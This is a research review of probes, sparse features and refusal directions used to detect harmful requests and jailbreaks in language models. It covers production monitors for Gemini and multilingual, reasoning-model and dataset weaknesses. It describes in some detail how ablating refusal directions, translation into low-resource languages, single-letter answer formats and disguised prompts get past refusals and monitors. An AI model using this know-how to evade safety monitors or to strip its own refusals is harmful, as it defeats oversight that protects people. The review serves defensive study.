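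The labels explain less of the gap in Gemma. Relabelling puts the dense probe ahead of the sparse one, but the dense probe still detected only 48% of the disguised requests, far below what an AUROC of 0.999 would suggest. Some of the shortfall may come from the training data. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind included jailbreaks and harmless tasks with harmful vocabulary, whereas this probe was trained only on plain requests. WildJailbreak's disguises also replace the incriminating words, while the Google DeepMind jailbreaks mostly added text to a request. The two studies used different sizes of Gemma, and a badly placed threshold lowers accuracy but doesn't affect AUROC. Gemma itself may also contribute, since its harm features were half as active when such jailbreaks worked, leaving less for a probe to detect.

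The sparse probe scores high because its features had already been found to affect refusal and, in Gemma, they lose most of their activity when a jailbreak works. It therefore tends to classify successful jailbreaks as harmless. As a monitor for harmful intent, it would have missed 85% of successful jailbreaks in Gemma and 66% in Llama, which are the requests a monitor most needs to catch.

It might still predict refusal well, but this test doesn't establish that either. Every disguised request in the test had succeeded as a jailbreak, so a probe that only distinguished plain wording from disguised wording would get the same score. The test would also need failed jailbreaks, which a real refusal detector should classify as refused. The dense probe would need training on refusal labels too, because training it to recognise harm doesn't teach it to separate the harmful requests the model refuses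 from those it answers.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), a study of attention heads, reports separate evidence that harm remains detectable after a jailbreak, since safety-relevant activations can persist in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B even when the attack succeeds. Its detector first finds places in the model where the activations for harmful and harmless prompts hardly overlap. It then puts these activations on a common scale, combines the strongest ones into a score and flags the prompt if the score is high enough. Like a probe, it needs only one pass through the model and no intervention.

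Kirch and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. The probes worked on familiar attacks but often transferred poorly to types of attack they hadn't seen. This may be because different attacks suppress refusal in different ways, so a probe trained on one need not recognise another. A harmful request remains harmful under every attack, which may explain why harm detection transfers better.

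### More datasets and larger models

Smith and colleagues tested only one concept, and sparse probes might do better on others. In a parallel study, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 two-way classification tasks, from identifying the topic of a news headline to judging whether one sentence logically implies another. They ran most of their experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

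Trying many SAEs on every task and reporting the best would make SAEs look good by luck. To avoid this, the researchers picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data for each task, then measured its performance on the test data. They did this once with five standard methods and once with sparse probes added. With plenty of training data, sparse probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly as a result. Adding them made no meaningful difference when there were few training examples or one class was rare. When many labels were wrong, validation data couldn't be trusted to pick a method, so the researchers compared the probes directly, and the ordinary probe also did better there.

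Kantamneni and colleagues also tested probes on altered prompts, such as translations, in eight tasks. Sparse probes often generalised worse than logistic regression on whole activations. In one task, recognising sentences that contain the phrase "living room", a single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it wasn't active on the French translation of the phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", gave no sign of this limitation. A feature for harmful requests could be similarly tied to particular words, which is one of the explanations Yeo and colleagues give for how Gemma's harm features behave on disguised prompts.

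Removing features that a language model judged irrelevant helped somewhat. On two of the tasks with changed prompts, keeping only the most relevant of eight features raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the losses from changing the prompts, so spurious features were probably not the main problem. This was roughly the kind of test Marks prefers, although a language model chose the features and there were only a few tasks.

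An earlier Anthropic study of biology-related misuse had found a slight advantage for sparse features. Its classifier used each feature's maximum over the whole prompt instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the comparison gave the SAE probe access to every token and the dense probe access to only one. They therefore built a dense probe that could read the whole prompt too, using learned attention weights:

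score = Σ αₜ(v·xₜ), where αₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σ exp(q·xₛ)

Here q determines each token's weight, and v determines what the probe detects at that token. When this probe was added to the alternatives, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%, so more than half of its apparent advantage had come from comparison with a weak baseline.

The researchers did find one notable use for a sparse feature. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, this feature alone was considerably more accurate than the dense probe, which had learned from the faulty labels. But the researchers could also find the same errors by inspecting where the dense probe disagreed with the labels. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark of methods for steering models and detecting concepts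 in Gemma 2, also found that SAEs were not competitive, and that methods such as the difference in means did best at detection.

The largest comparison of jailbreak detection methods so far is SAEGuardBench, a preprint benchmark of eight methods on six datasets. *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that sparse features did worse than raw activations on all four models.

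| Model | AUROC, raw activations | AUROC, sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

The difference has the same sign as in the Google DeepMind study but is much larger in the three smaller models. A score of 0.477 is slightly worse than guessing, so the SAE may not have suited the data, or the model as the benchmark used it. The difference is much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but one large model is not enough to show that size is the reason.

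Rahman attributes the gap to the SAE training loss, which favors explaining whatever varies most in the activations, and that may have little to do with safety. Suppose activations vary by ±10 along a direction for topic and by only ±0.5 along a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. An SAE that reproduces the topic direction and drops the other leaves a squared error of 0.25 out of 100.25, so it explains 99.8% of the variance, but a probe on its output could no longer tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

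The benchmark provides some direct evidence for this account. One of the main directions separating safe from unsafe prompts accounts for 13% of the variance in the SAE's reconstruction and 58% of the variance in what the SAE leaves out. Giving a classifier both the sparse features and the raw activations restored 88% to 106% of the raw probe's performance, as expected if the raw activations contained the missing information. The account also fits the losses Smith and colleagues measured on reconstructions.

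Rahman proposes detecting harmful prompts with a probe on raw activations and using sparse features to explain why prompts were flagged. Detection had an AUROC of 0.957 on jailbreak datasets held out of training, and 98% of harmful prompts had a safety-related concept among their ten most active features. It would help to know the same figure for harmless prompts, particularly those with alarming vocabulary, because these concepts explain very little if they appear for almost every prompt. An active feature also doesn't show why the probe flagged a prompt, since the probe uses the raw activations.

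### Probes in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind prepared probes for real use. The probes had to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks so that the system could intervene before Gemini 2.5 Flash answered. This is harder than separating HarmBench from Alpaca, because attackers and defenders ask about the same things. Someone asking how a past data breach exploited a piece of software may be a student, and someone who wants code checked for weaknesses may well own it.

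Probes are attractive mainly because they are cheap to run. Checking every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of running the service. A probe uses activations that the first model has already computed, and Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

Their first probes broke down on long inputs. The simplest one scores every token and takes the average:

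score = (1/n) Σ w·xᵢ

If a harmful request of 50 tokens, each scoring 10, sits inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, each scoring −1, the average score is about −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. In the team's tests, the averaging probe missed 99% of harmful requests accompanied by very long stretches of code. An attention probe like the one Kantamneni and colleagues used can in principle give all its weight to the harmful passage. But the probe was trained on short prompts and didn't learn to do this among a million tokens, and it missed 88% of the requests.

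Taking the maximum solves the dilution problem and creates another. The more tokens a prompt has, the more likely it is that one of them gets a high score by accident. An earlier Anthropic method softens the maximum with a moving average, in which each token's score counts for half and everything before it for the other half:

mⱼ = 0.5sⱼ + 0.5mⱼ₋₁

The prompt's score is the highest value that m reaches. On long inputs, this method missed only 1.7% of attacks but flagged 13.6% of harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe has several scoring vectors and adds up each vector's highest score anywhere in the prompt. Most versions also flagged too many long harmless prompts, and the worst flagged 82% of them.

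The design they selected for further tests combines averaging with a maximum. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest one:

score = max over windows of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, αⱼ is its attention weight, and both sums cover only the tokens in the window. A single high-scoring token has less influence when its neighbours score low, but a short harmful passage can fill a whole window, so code outside the window doesn't lower that window's score.

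The table compares these classifiers on long inputs and on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as narratives to disguise them. The last column shows the average error over nine test sets, where the error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Narrative attacks missed | Weighted error |
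|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.2% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Sliding-window probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
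| Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifier | 0.2% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 2.21% |

Training the attention probe directly on long inputs gave the lowest weighted error of any probe, but made training 22 times as expensive because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory. The sliding-window probe came close after training only on short prompts. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, searched about 2,500 designs and found another probe that did about as well, with an error of 2.53%. The differences between the best designs weren't statistically significant.

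In Kramár and colleagues' main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both have a lower weighted error than every probe, so these results don't support the paper's claim that one probe outperforms all the language models tested. The best probes beat the smaller Flash-Lite, and the paper's more modest claim that they perform comparably to Flash and Pro at a fraction of the cost is fair.

A low weighted error can hide serious failures. The sliding-window probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, but it missed 42.5% of the narrative attacks and 26% of attacks that unfold over several messages. It missed only 2.4% of jailbreaks from public sources, compared with 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The error is weighted to account for almost all traffic being harmless, since a probe with many false alarms would be unusable however many attacks it caught.

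Since the probe costs less to run and the language model is more accurate on unfamiliar attacks, the team also combined them in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade accepts prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain ones to the language model. A cascade that consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash for about 8% of prompts had a lower error than either classifier alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The error bars overlap widely, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the improvement in accuracy.

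Drawing on these findings, Google has since put probes that detect cyberattack requests into Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues cite two Anthropic papers as evidence that probes are a promising way to detect misuse with little compute. A 2025 study of classifiers that reuse a model's activations tested cascades and introduced the moving-average probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from 2026, uses probes that read activations from every layer, whereas Kramár and colleagues' probes read one layer in the middle of the model.

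These probes are still not secure against an attacker who studies the defence and keeps adjusting the attack. Kramár and colleagues found that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of such adaptive attacks, and cite work suggesting that doing so may be impossible.

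## Reasoning models, other languages and fixed answer formats

Most experiments on refusal directions and features use short English requests and models that start answering immediately. A refusal direction works less predictably under other conditions. A reasoning model's refusal can form partway through its chain of thought, requests in some languages produce only a weak refusal signal, and models rarely refuse when told to answer with a single letter.

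### How far the reasoning settles the answer

Yamaguchi and colleagues studied four open reasoning models. Three are distilled, meaning their developers trained them to imitate text from a larger model. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, learned through reinforcement learning and had explicit safety training.

For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, the researchers had a model write five chains of thought, and then five answers after each chain. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT and compared the standard deviation over all 25 answers to a prompt with the standard deviation over the five answers that follow the same chain. If half the chains always lead to refusal (a score of 0) and the other half always lead to full compliance (a score of 1), the standard deviation is 0.5 over all the answers and 0 within each chain.

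| Model | Mean score | Spread over all answers to a prompt | Spread after one chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Once GPT-OSS-20B has written its reasoning, its answer hardly varies. The averages for the other models can overstate the effect of the chain of thought, because five answers tend to vary less than 25 even if the chain of thought has no effect. If a model complied at random 4% of the time, the standard deviation would average about 0.15 over 25 answers but 0.08 over five, since most sets of five would contain no compliance. Individual prompts are better evidence that the chain of thought affects the answer. On one request about identity theft, the distilled Llama's five chains of thought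 led to average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, with no variation among the answers that followed each chain.

The researchers took 32 prompts of this kind, cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each point. The first sentence often settled the outcome in the distilled Llama, while the outcome settled more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B. Two opening sentences that restated the same request in slightly different words led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In the printed examples, openings that mentioned someone asking for the harmful help nearly always led to refusal. The same openings had broadly similar effects in the distilled Qwen, perhaps because both distilled models learned from DeepSeek-R1. But the researchers chose these prompts because the reasoning decided the outcome, so the results don't show how often a first sentence matters in general.

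*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a linear probe to track the refusal signal during reasoning. In models that did poorly on safety tests, the signal stayed about as high as in safer models for most of the reasoning, then fell abruptly at the last few tokens. Safer models showed little or no drop. This late drop may therefore explain some harmful answers, although a probe can't show that the signal affected them.

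### Steering a model that reasons first

Yamaguchi and colleagues computed two refusal directions for each model, one from the template tokens before the chain of thought and one from the chain of thought. The two directions had low cosine similarity, and ablating either made all four models refuse less. In GPT-OSS-20B, for example, ablating the first direction lowered the refusal rate on 487 test prompts from 93.4% to 7.0%, and ablating the second lowered it to 3.5%.

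A harder test used 24 prompts that all four models normally refused. After ablation, the average score ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and the direction. GPT-OSS-20B's score was middling after ablation of the first direction because the damage left 40% of its outputs unfinished, and these counted as 0. Nearly all the finished outputs complied. Ablating the chain-of-thought direction also typically lowered scores on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value.

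Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a single direction separates refusal from general ability less cleanly in reasoning models. Part of the difference may come from the selection method. Arditi and colleagues rejected candidate directions that changed the model's behaviour on harmless prompts, while Yamaguchi and colleagues chose layers by how much the model complied with harmful requests after ablation and whether its output stayed coherent.

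*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of steering from the effect of the reasoning. The researchers used the distilled Llama and 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests, all of which the model refused without intervention. They subtracted a difference in means from the activations and either kept the original chain of thought, removed it, or let the model write a new one.

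| Steering away from refusal | Chain of thought | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | original | 0% |
| Direction from the end of the request | original | 39% |
| Direction from the end of the reasoning | original | 43% |
| Direction from the end of the request | removed | 70% |
| Direction from the end of the request | rewritten during steering | 94% |
| None | rewritten during earlier steering | 48% |

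They attribute refusal to both the activations and the written reasoning. In their account, the original reasoning counteracts the steering, so removing it raises compliance, and letting the model rewrite it raises compliance further. The last row shows that the rewritten reasoning still has an effect after steering stops, though only about half as large.

Yang and colleagues also propose that the original reasoning rebuilds the refusal signal inside the model, but these experiments measure only the final answers. The model may be continuing a text that has already argued for refusing. The steering rates also seem to be the best across layers. The scorer, a version of Llama Guard, agreed with human labels on only 86% of 50 answers, though phrase matching would have been worse because it recognised only 36% of the refusals. These limits make the gap between 39% and 43% too small to interpret,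 but the gap between 39% and 94% is large enough. The experiments also used only one model and 100 prompts, which is a narrow basis for a claim about reasoning models in general.

### A direction shared across languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated the prompts that Arditi and colleagues used into 13 other languages. They call a language "safety-aligned" if a model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. Yoruba was the clear exception, as three models answered 57% to 83% of harmful requests in it, compared with under 10% in English.

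Ablating the English refusal direction greatly increased harmful compliance in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai increased it about as much, to near or above 90% in the other safety-aligned languages. Adding a direction reduced compliance. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the English direction reduced it to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

The directions for different languages were roughly parallel. In an invented example, suppose the second coordinate of an activation represents the language. The English averages are (5, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones, and the Thai averages are (3.5, 6) and (1.5, 6). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one cancels the language coordinate and leaves (4, 0) for English and (2, 0) for Thai. These point the same way, so ablating either direction affects both languages. But if the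 model refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 3, the average harmful request exceeds the threshold by 2 in English and by only 0.5 in Thai, so more harmful Thai requests would fall below it.

Wang and colleagues explain translation jailbreaks this way, and they found that harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct groups outside English. However, their measure of separation doesn't track refusal well. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba, yet the model answered 3.5% of harmful requests in German and 82.9% in Yoruba.

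The way they prepared the data also favours parallel directions. They used translations of the same prompts in every language, so any difference in topic or style between AdvBench and Alpaca would appear in every language too. They also removed harmful prompts that the model would probably answer, so each direction came from requests on which refusal worked in that language.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model answered in each language after ablation.

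| Direction ablated | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

Compliance in Bashkir and Tajik starts so high that it has little room to rise. Ivanova therefore divides each change by the largest possible increase:

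Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For the English direction on Bashkir requests, Δ is (0.977 − 0.879) / 0.121 = 0.81. The Tajik direction has a Δ of 0 on Tajik requests. The Bashkir direction has a Δ of −1.30 on Bashkir requests because ablating it made the model answer fewer harmful requests.

The English direction works in all four languages, but directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses transfer poorly. In the table, the Tajik direction raised compliance on Belarusian requests from 24.7% to 71.9%, a Δ of 0.63, which contradicts Ivanova's statement that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably change refusal in any language tested. A direction from a poorly aligned language can evidently still overlap with the shared one. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer used for English, but the two were more similar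 in later layers, so the choice of layer may also matter. All the prompts were machine-translated, and no native speaker checked them.

### Harm that doesn't trigger refusal

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) asked whether models fail to recognise harm in other languages or recognise it and still answer. They grouped 18 languages into four tiers by the amount of available training data, and paired 385 AdvBench requests with harmless versions of similar structure and length. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

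For each language, Ifebi and colleagues trained a probe to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The AUROC was at least 0.85 in the first three tiers, but in the fourth it approached 0.5 for Yoruba and Zulu in late layers. In the third tier, which includes Hindi and Swahili, harmful requests were still easy to distinguish from harmless ones, yet the models often answered them. The researchers call this subthreshold activation, meaning that the harm signal's component along the English refusal direction is too small to trigger a refusal. In the fourth tier, the harm signal often seems to be missing.

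They also fitted a cone of five refusal directions, following Wollschläger and colleagues. Only the first direction separated harmful from harmless prompts across languages, and it hardly did so in the lowest tier. The other four had near-zero or negative separation outside English. If this holds up, the additional refusal directions found in English may generalize less well to other languages than the main one.

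These measurements involve no interventions, so they don't show that a weak projection causes the harmful answers. The study uses a threshold of 0.95 for every model, although the separation along the first direction in English ranges from 2.8 in Llama to 9.7 in Qwen. It also reports that the harm probes for English and for the lowest tier are nearly perpendicular. But noisy probes with thousands of weights can be nearly perpendicular even if they detect the same thing, so comparing two English probes trained on different prompts would help interpret this result. Some refusals in Yoruba do depend on the shared direction, since Wang and colleagues raised Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87% by ablating the English direction.

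### Why a single feature may not transfer

A small study posted on an online forum examined sparse features in Gemma 2 2B, using JailbreakBench prompts that a language model had translated into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish. One feature predicted refusal in English (regression coefficient 0.98) but non-refusal in Japanese (−0.79). Many other features that predicted refusal in English predicted it less well in the other languages.

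This is very weak evidence. The SAE has about 16,000 features, and a 5% significance test could select up to 800 of them by chance. Features chosen for a strong correlation in one sample also tend to have a weaker one in the next, even in the same language. The answers were only 30 tokens long, which might cut off a Japanese refusal that begins with a polite preamble. Nobody checked the translations or changed the feature to see what it does, and the write-up is inconsistent about which layer the feature came from.

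The result is still compatible with a shared refusal direction, because different features can add up to the same vector. Suppose harmful English requests activate two features, with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at strength 5, while harmful Japanese requests activate one feature with direction (1, 0) at strength 8. The total is (8, 0) in both languages, although they share no features. Ablating the direction (1, 0) removes the whole signal in either language, but ablating the first English feature has no effect on the Japanese requests.

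A feature's correlation with refusal can also change between languages without its effect changing. The decoder gives the feature the same direction in every language, but the requests that activate it vary. A feature could push towards refusal whenever it is active and still be more active on Japanese requests that the model answers. To test this, researchers would have to amplify and suppress the same feature in both languages, then select a new set of features in Japanese and compare the summed directions of the two sets.

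### Answering with a single letter

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) uses WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, along with open-ended versions made by removing the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B refused some open-ended questions in most of ten attempts, but almost never refused the same questions when it had to choose a letter. It chose the correct letter about as often for those questions as for ones it never refused.

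On questions that Llama usually refused but could answer correctly, adding an instruction to reply with only a letter lowered the probability of "I", the usual first word of its refusals, from about 0.5 to 0.05. Telling the model that the question was multiple-choice, without restricting the reply, had much less effect.

The activations were also less similar to the refusal direction in the letter format. At layer 11 of Llama, the activations for usually refused questions had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with that direction in the open-ended format and about 0.035 in the letter format. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and plainly harmful ones 0.34. Larger components in other directions could also lower the cosine similarity, but to explain the whole difference, the letter-format activations would have to be about three times as long as the open-ended ones.

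Epifantsev and colleagues propose that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When they ablated the ten attention heads that contributed most to the letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads in the same layers changed little. This supports some competition over the first word of the answer. But the heads are in layers 24 to 31, so they can't weaken the refusal direction at layer 11. The instruction must have an earlier effect, which they didn't trace. In Qwen3 8B, the difference in cosine similarity was slight, and ablating the heads didn't restore refusal.

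The study did not measure a separate harmfulness direction, so it does not establish whether the model still recognizes harm. Its refusal direction came from prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, so a lower similarity could reflect weaker recognition of harm, a weaker tendency to refuse, or both. The correct answers show only that the model still has the hazardous knowledge.

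The closest evidence comes from tool requests, where a harm direction from ordinary conversations still works. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* found that directions computed from tool requests also work on ordinary conversations, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.94. However, the directions for the two formats weren't identical, and a tool call doesn't restrict the answer to one letter. A direct test would measure the harmfulness direction at the end of each WMDP question, with and without the instruction.

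## Faults in the harmful-request datasets

Most of the directions, probes and features described so far come from comparing AdvBench or HarmBench with Alpaca. Prompts in these collections differ in sentence form, vocabulary and topic as well as harmfulness, and a method that looks for differences between the two groups finds all of these at once. AdvBench also contains many near-copies of the same request, and later collections reuse some of its prompts. These faults weaken some conclusions much more than others.

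### Questions and instructions

Smith and colleagues found one accidental difference between HarmBench and Alpaca when they ranked sparse features by how well each separated the two datasets. A feature for question marks was among the best, because Alpaca contained questions and HarmBench contained only instructions. The datasets also differed in other formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets. The team standardised the formatting before training its final probes, and doubts it would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

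To see what such a difference does to a direction, suppose an activation has only two coordinates. The first measures harm. The second measures sentence form, with positive values for instructions and negative values for questions. Harmful instructions average (3, 1) and harmless questions average (0, −3). The difference in means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is:

r̂ = (3, 4) / 5 = (0.6, 0.8)

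This direction depends more on sentence form than on harm. A harmless instruction at (0, 1) scores 0.8, while a harmful question at (3, −3) scores 1.8 − 2.4 = −0.6, so the harmless prompt scores as more harmful. A threshold of 0.1, halfway between the training averages of 2.6 and −2.4, easily separates those averages but misclassifies both new prompts. The real confound is milder than in this example because Alpaca contains many instructions as well as questions.

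A linear probe has the same weakness, and testing it on held-out data from the same collections won't reveal it. The mistake is easier to see with sparse features. An SAE may represent question marks and harm with separate features, so a ranking by difference in mean activation returns a question-mark feature along with the relevant ones, and anyone who reads the texts that activate it can discard it. A dense probe mixes the two into one vector, but it can still be checked. Smith and colleagues point out that Kantamneni and colleagues exposed similar problems by looking at the ordinary texts that a probe scored highest.

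### How much word counts can do

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how far a classifier could get from the words alone. They paired collections of harmful prompts, including AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, with collections of harmless ones, including Alpaca. Probes on the last token's final activation were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. For comparison, the researchers trained naive Bayes classifiers, which count how often each n-gram (a run of n adjacent words) occurs in the two groups:

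score = ln(P(harmful) / P(harmless)) + Σ ln(P(w | harmful) / P(w | harmless))

The sum covers every n-gram w in the prompt. If "tutorial" is ten times as common in the harmful prompts as in the harmless ones, each occurrence adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the score, whatever the tutorial is about. Using single words and word pairs as features, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, usually above 95%.

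The depth of the probe hardly mattered either. On a mixture of Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval, another collection of harmful prompts, probes on the first layer reached 94% to 98%. A model has done very little processing by then, so the two collections must differ almost directly in their wording.

These results show that the usual test is too easy, but they don't show that the probes rely on word counts, because a probe that detected harm would also score above 98%. Testing probes on datasets they weren't trained on gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues trained probes on seven models using Alpaca and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested the probes on HarmBench, AdvBench and Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions. The table gives the range over the seven models.

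| Harmful prompts used for training | Dolly classed as harmless | HarmBench classed as harmful | AdvBench classed as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 79–88% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 89–95% | 0–8% | 0–15% |

A probe that misses nearly every HarmBench request does far worse than guessing, so its errors must be systematic. Sentence form could plausibly explain them, although Wang and colleagues don't test this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while most AdvBench prompts are instructions like those in Alpaca, so the confound would be the reverse of the one at Google DeepMind. In the two-coordinate example, training on harmful questions at (3, −3) and harmless instructions at (0, 1) gives the unit direction (0.6, −0.8). The training averages score 4.2 and −0.8, so the threshold halfway between them is 1.7. A harmful instruction at (3, 1) scores 1.0, so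 the probe classes it as harmless.

This collapse and the near-perfect OOD result of Smith and colleagues can both be correct, because the two studies used different metrics. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can fall to zero even if every harmful prompt still scores higher than every harmless one. Smith and colleagues report AUROC, which does not depend on the choice of threshold. They also removed the formatting cues and trained on a more varied set of prompts.

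### Same form, different content

To separate form from content, Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of each prompt with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts still classified 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts as harmful.

Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to paraphrase the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench prompts to remove their typical phrasing. The probes now classed 83% to 100% of the paraphrased prompts as harmless. They conclude that the probes had learned to recognise instructional phrasing rather than harm.

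The cleaned prompts support this conclusion better than the paraphrased ones. A probe might class any unfamiliar wording as harmless, as the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions apparently did with AdvBench, and its accuracy would then appear to recover on the paraphrases. To rule this out, the researchers would have to paraphrase the original harmful prompts too and check that the probes still flag them. Some of the cleaned prompts may also be odd. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to choose similar-sounding words, and one of the examples changes "launder money" to "lauder clothes". A probe that flags such a phrase might still classify ordinary harmless requests correctly.

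The researchers also asked three of the chat models whether prompts were safe, and the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. They take this as evidence that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use this understanding. But the prompts came from the original datasets, on which classifiers based on word counts also do well. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts would be more informative.

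### Near-copies and alarming words

AdvBench also contains many nearly identical requests, because its developers used a language model to write most of the dataset from examples of earlier requests. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured this duplication by converting each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning and calculating the cosine similarity of every pair. They counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt in the dataset reached a chosen threshold. They compared AdvBench with equally large samples from GSM8K, a mathematics test.

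At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench prompts had a near-copy, and at 0.99 more than 11% did. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of the GSM8K sample. HarmBench had far fewer near-copies. At 0.85, 16% of its 200 short requests had one, compared with 3.5% of the GSM8K sample. When Golchin and Wetter merged all prompts with a similarity above 0.9, AdvBench shrank from 520 requests to 207, while HarmBench kept all 200.

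The comparison with GSM8K is generous to AdvBench because nobody designed GSM8K to cover unusual cases, but harsh because its word problems are longer than AdvBench requests and so have more room to differ. Shared openings such as "Write a tutorial on" also make two requests look alike even when they ask for different things. Golchin and Wetter chose an embedding model that should limit this effect, and the requests in each group they print share a purpose as well as wording.

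Duplicates distort a difference in means because each copy counts separately. If a quarter of the harmful training prompts are versions of one hacking request, the resulting direction tilts towards hacking. This could matter because Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ considerably between topics. Duplicates also raise the firing rate of any feature for the repeated topic, which can make a narrow feature look general.

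Copies cause a different problem for probes, because they can end up on both sides of a random split. If a researcher trains on 80% of AdvBench and tests on the rest, as Wang and colleagues did in their in-distribution tests, a test prompt with one near-copy has an 80% chance of having that copy in the training set. For a prompt with two near-copies, the chance that at least one is in the training set is 96%. At the 0.95 threshold, more than a third of the test prompts would resemble a training prompt, so the probe could score well partly by memorizing individual requests.

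Golchin and Wetter also plotted the 40 most common words, word pairs and word triples in the two collections combined. The plots contain many phrases such as "steal sensitive information", "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught", which Golchin and Wetter call triggering cues. They argue that people with bad intentions seldom write this way, because it invites a refusal. The cues also include some instructional phrases, such as "step-by-step instructions", although the plots leave out verbs such as "write" and "develop".

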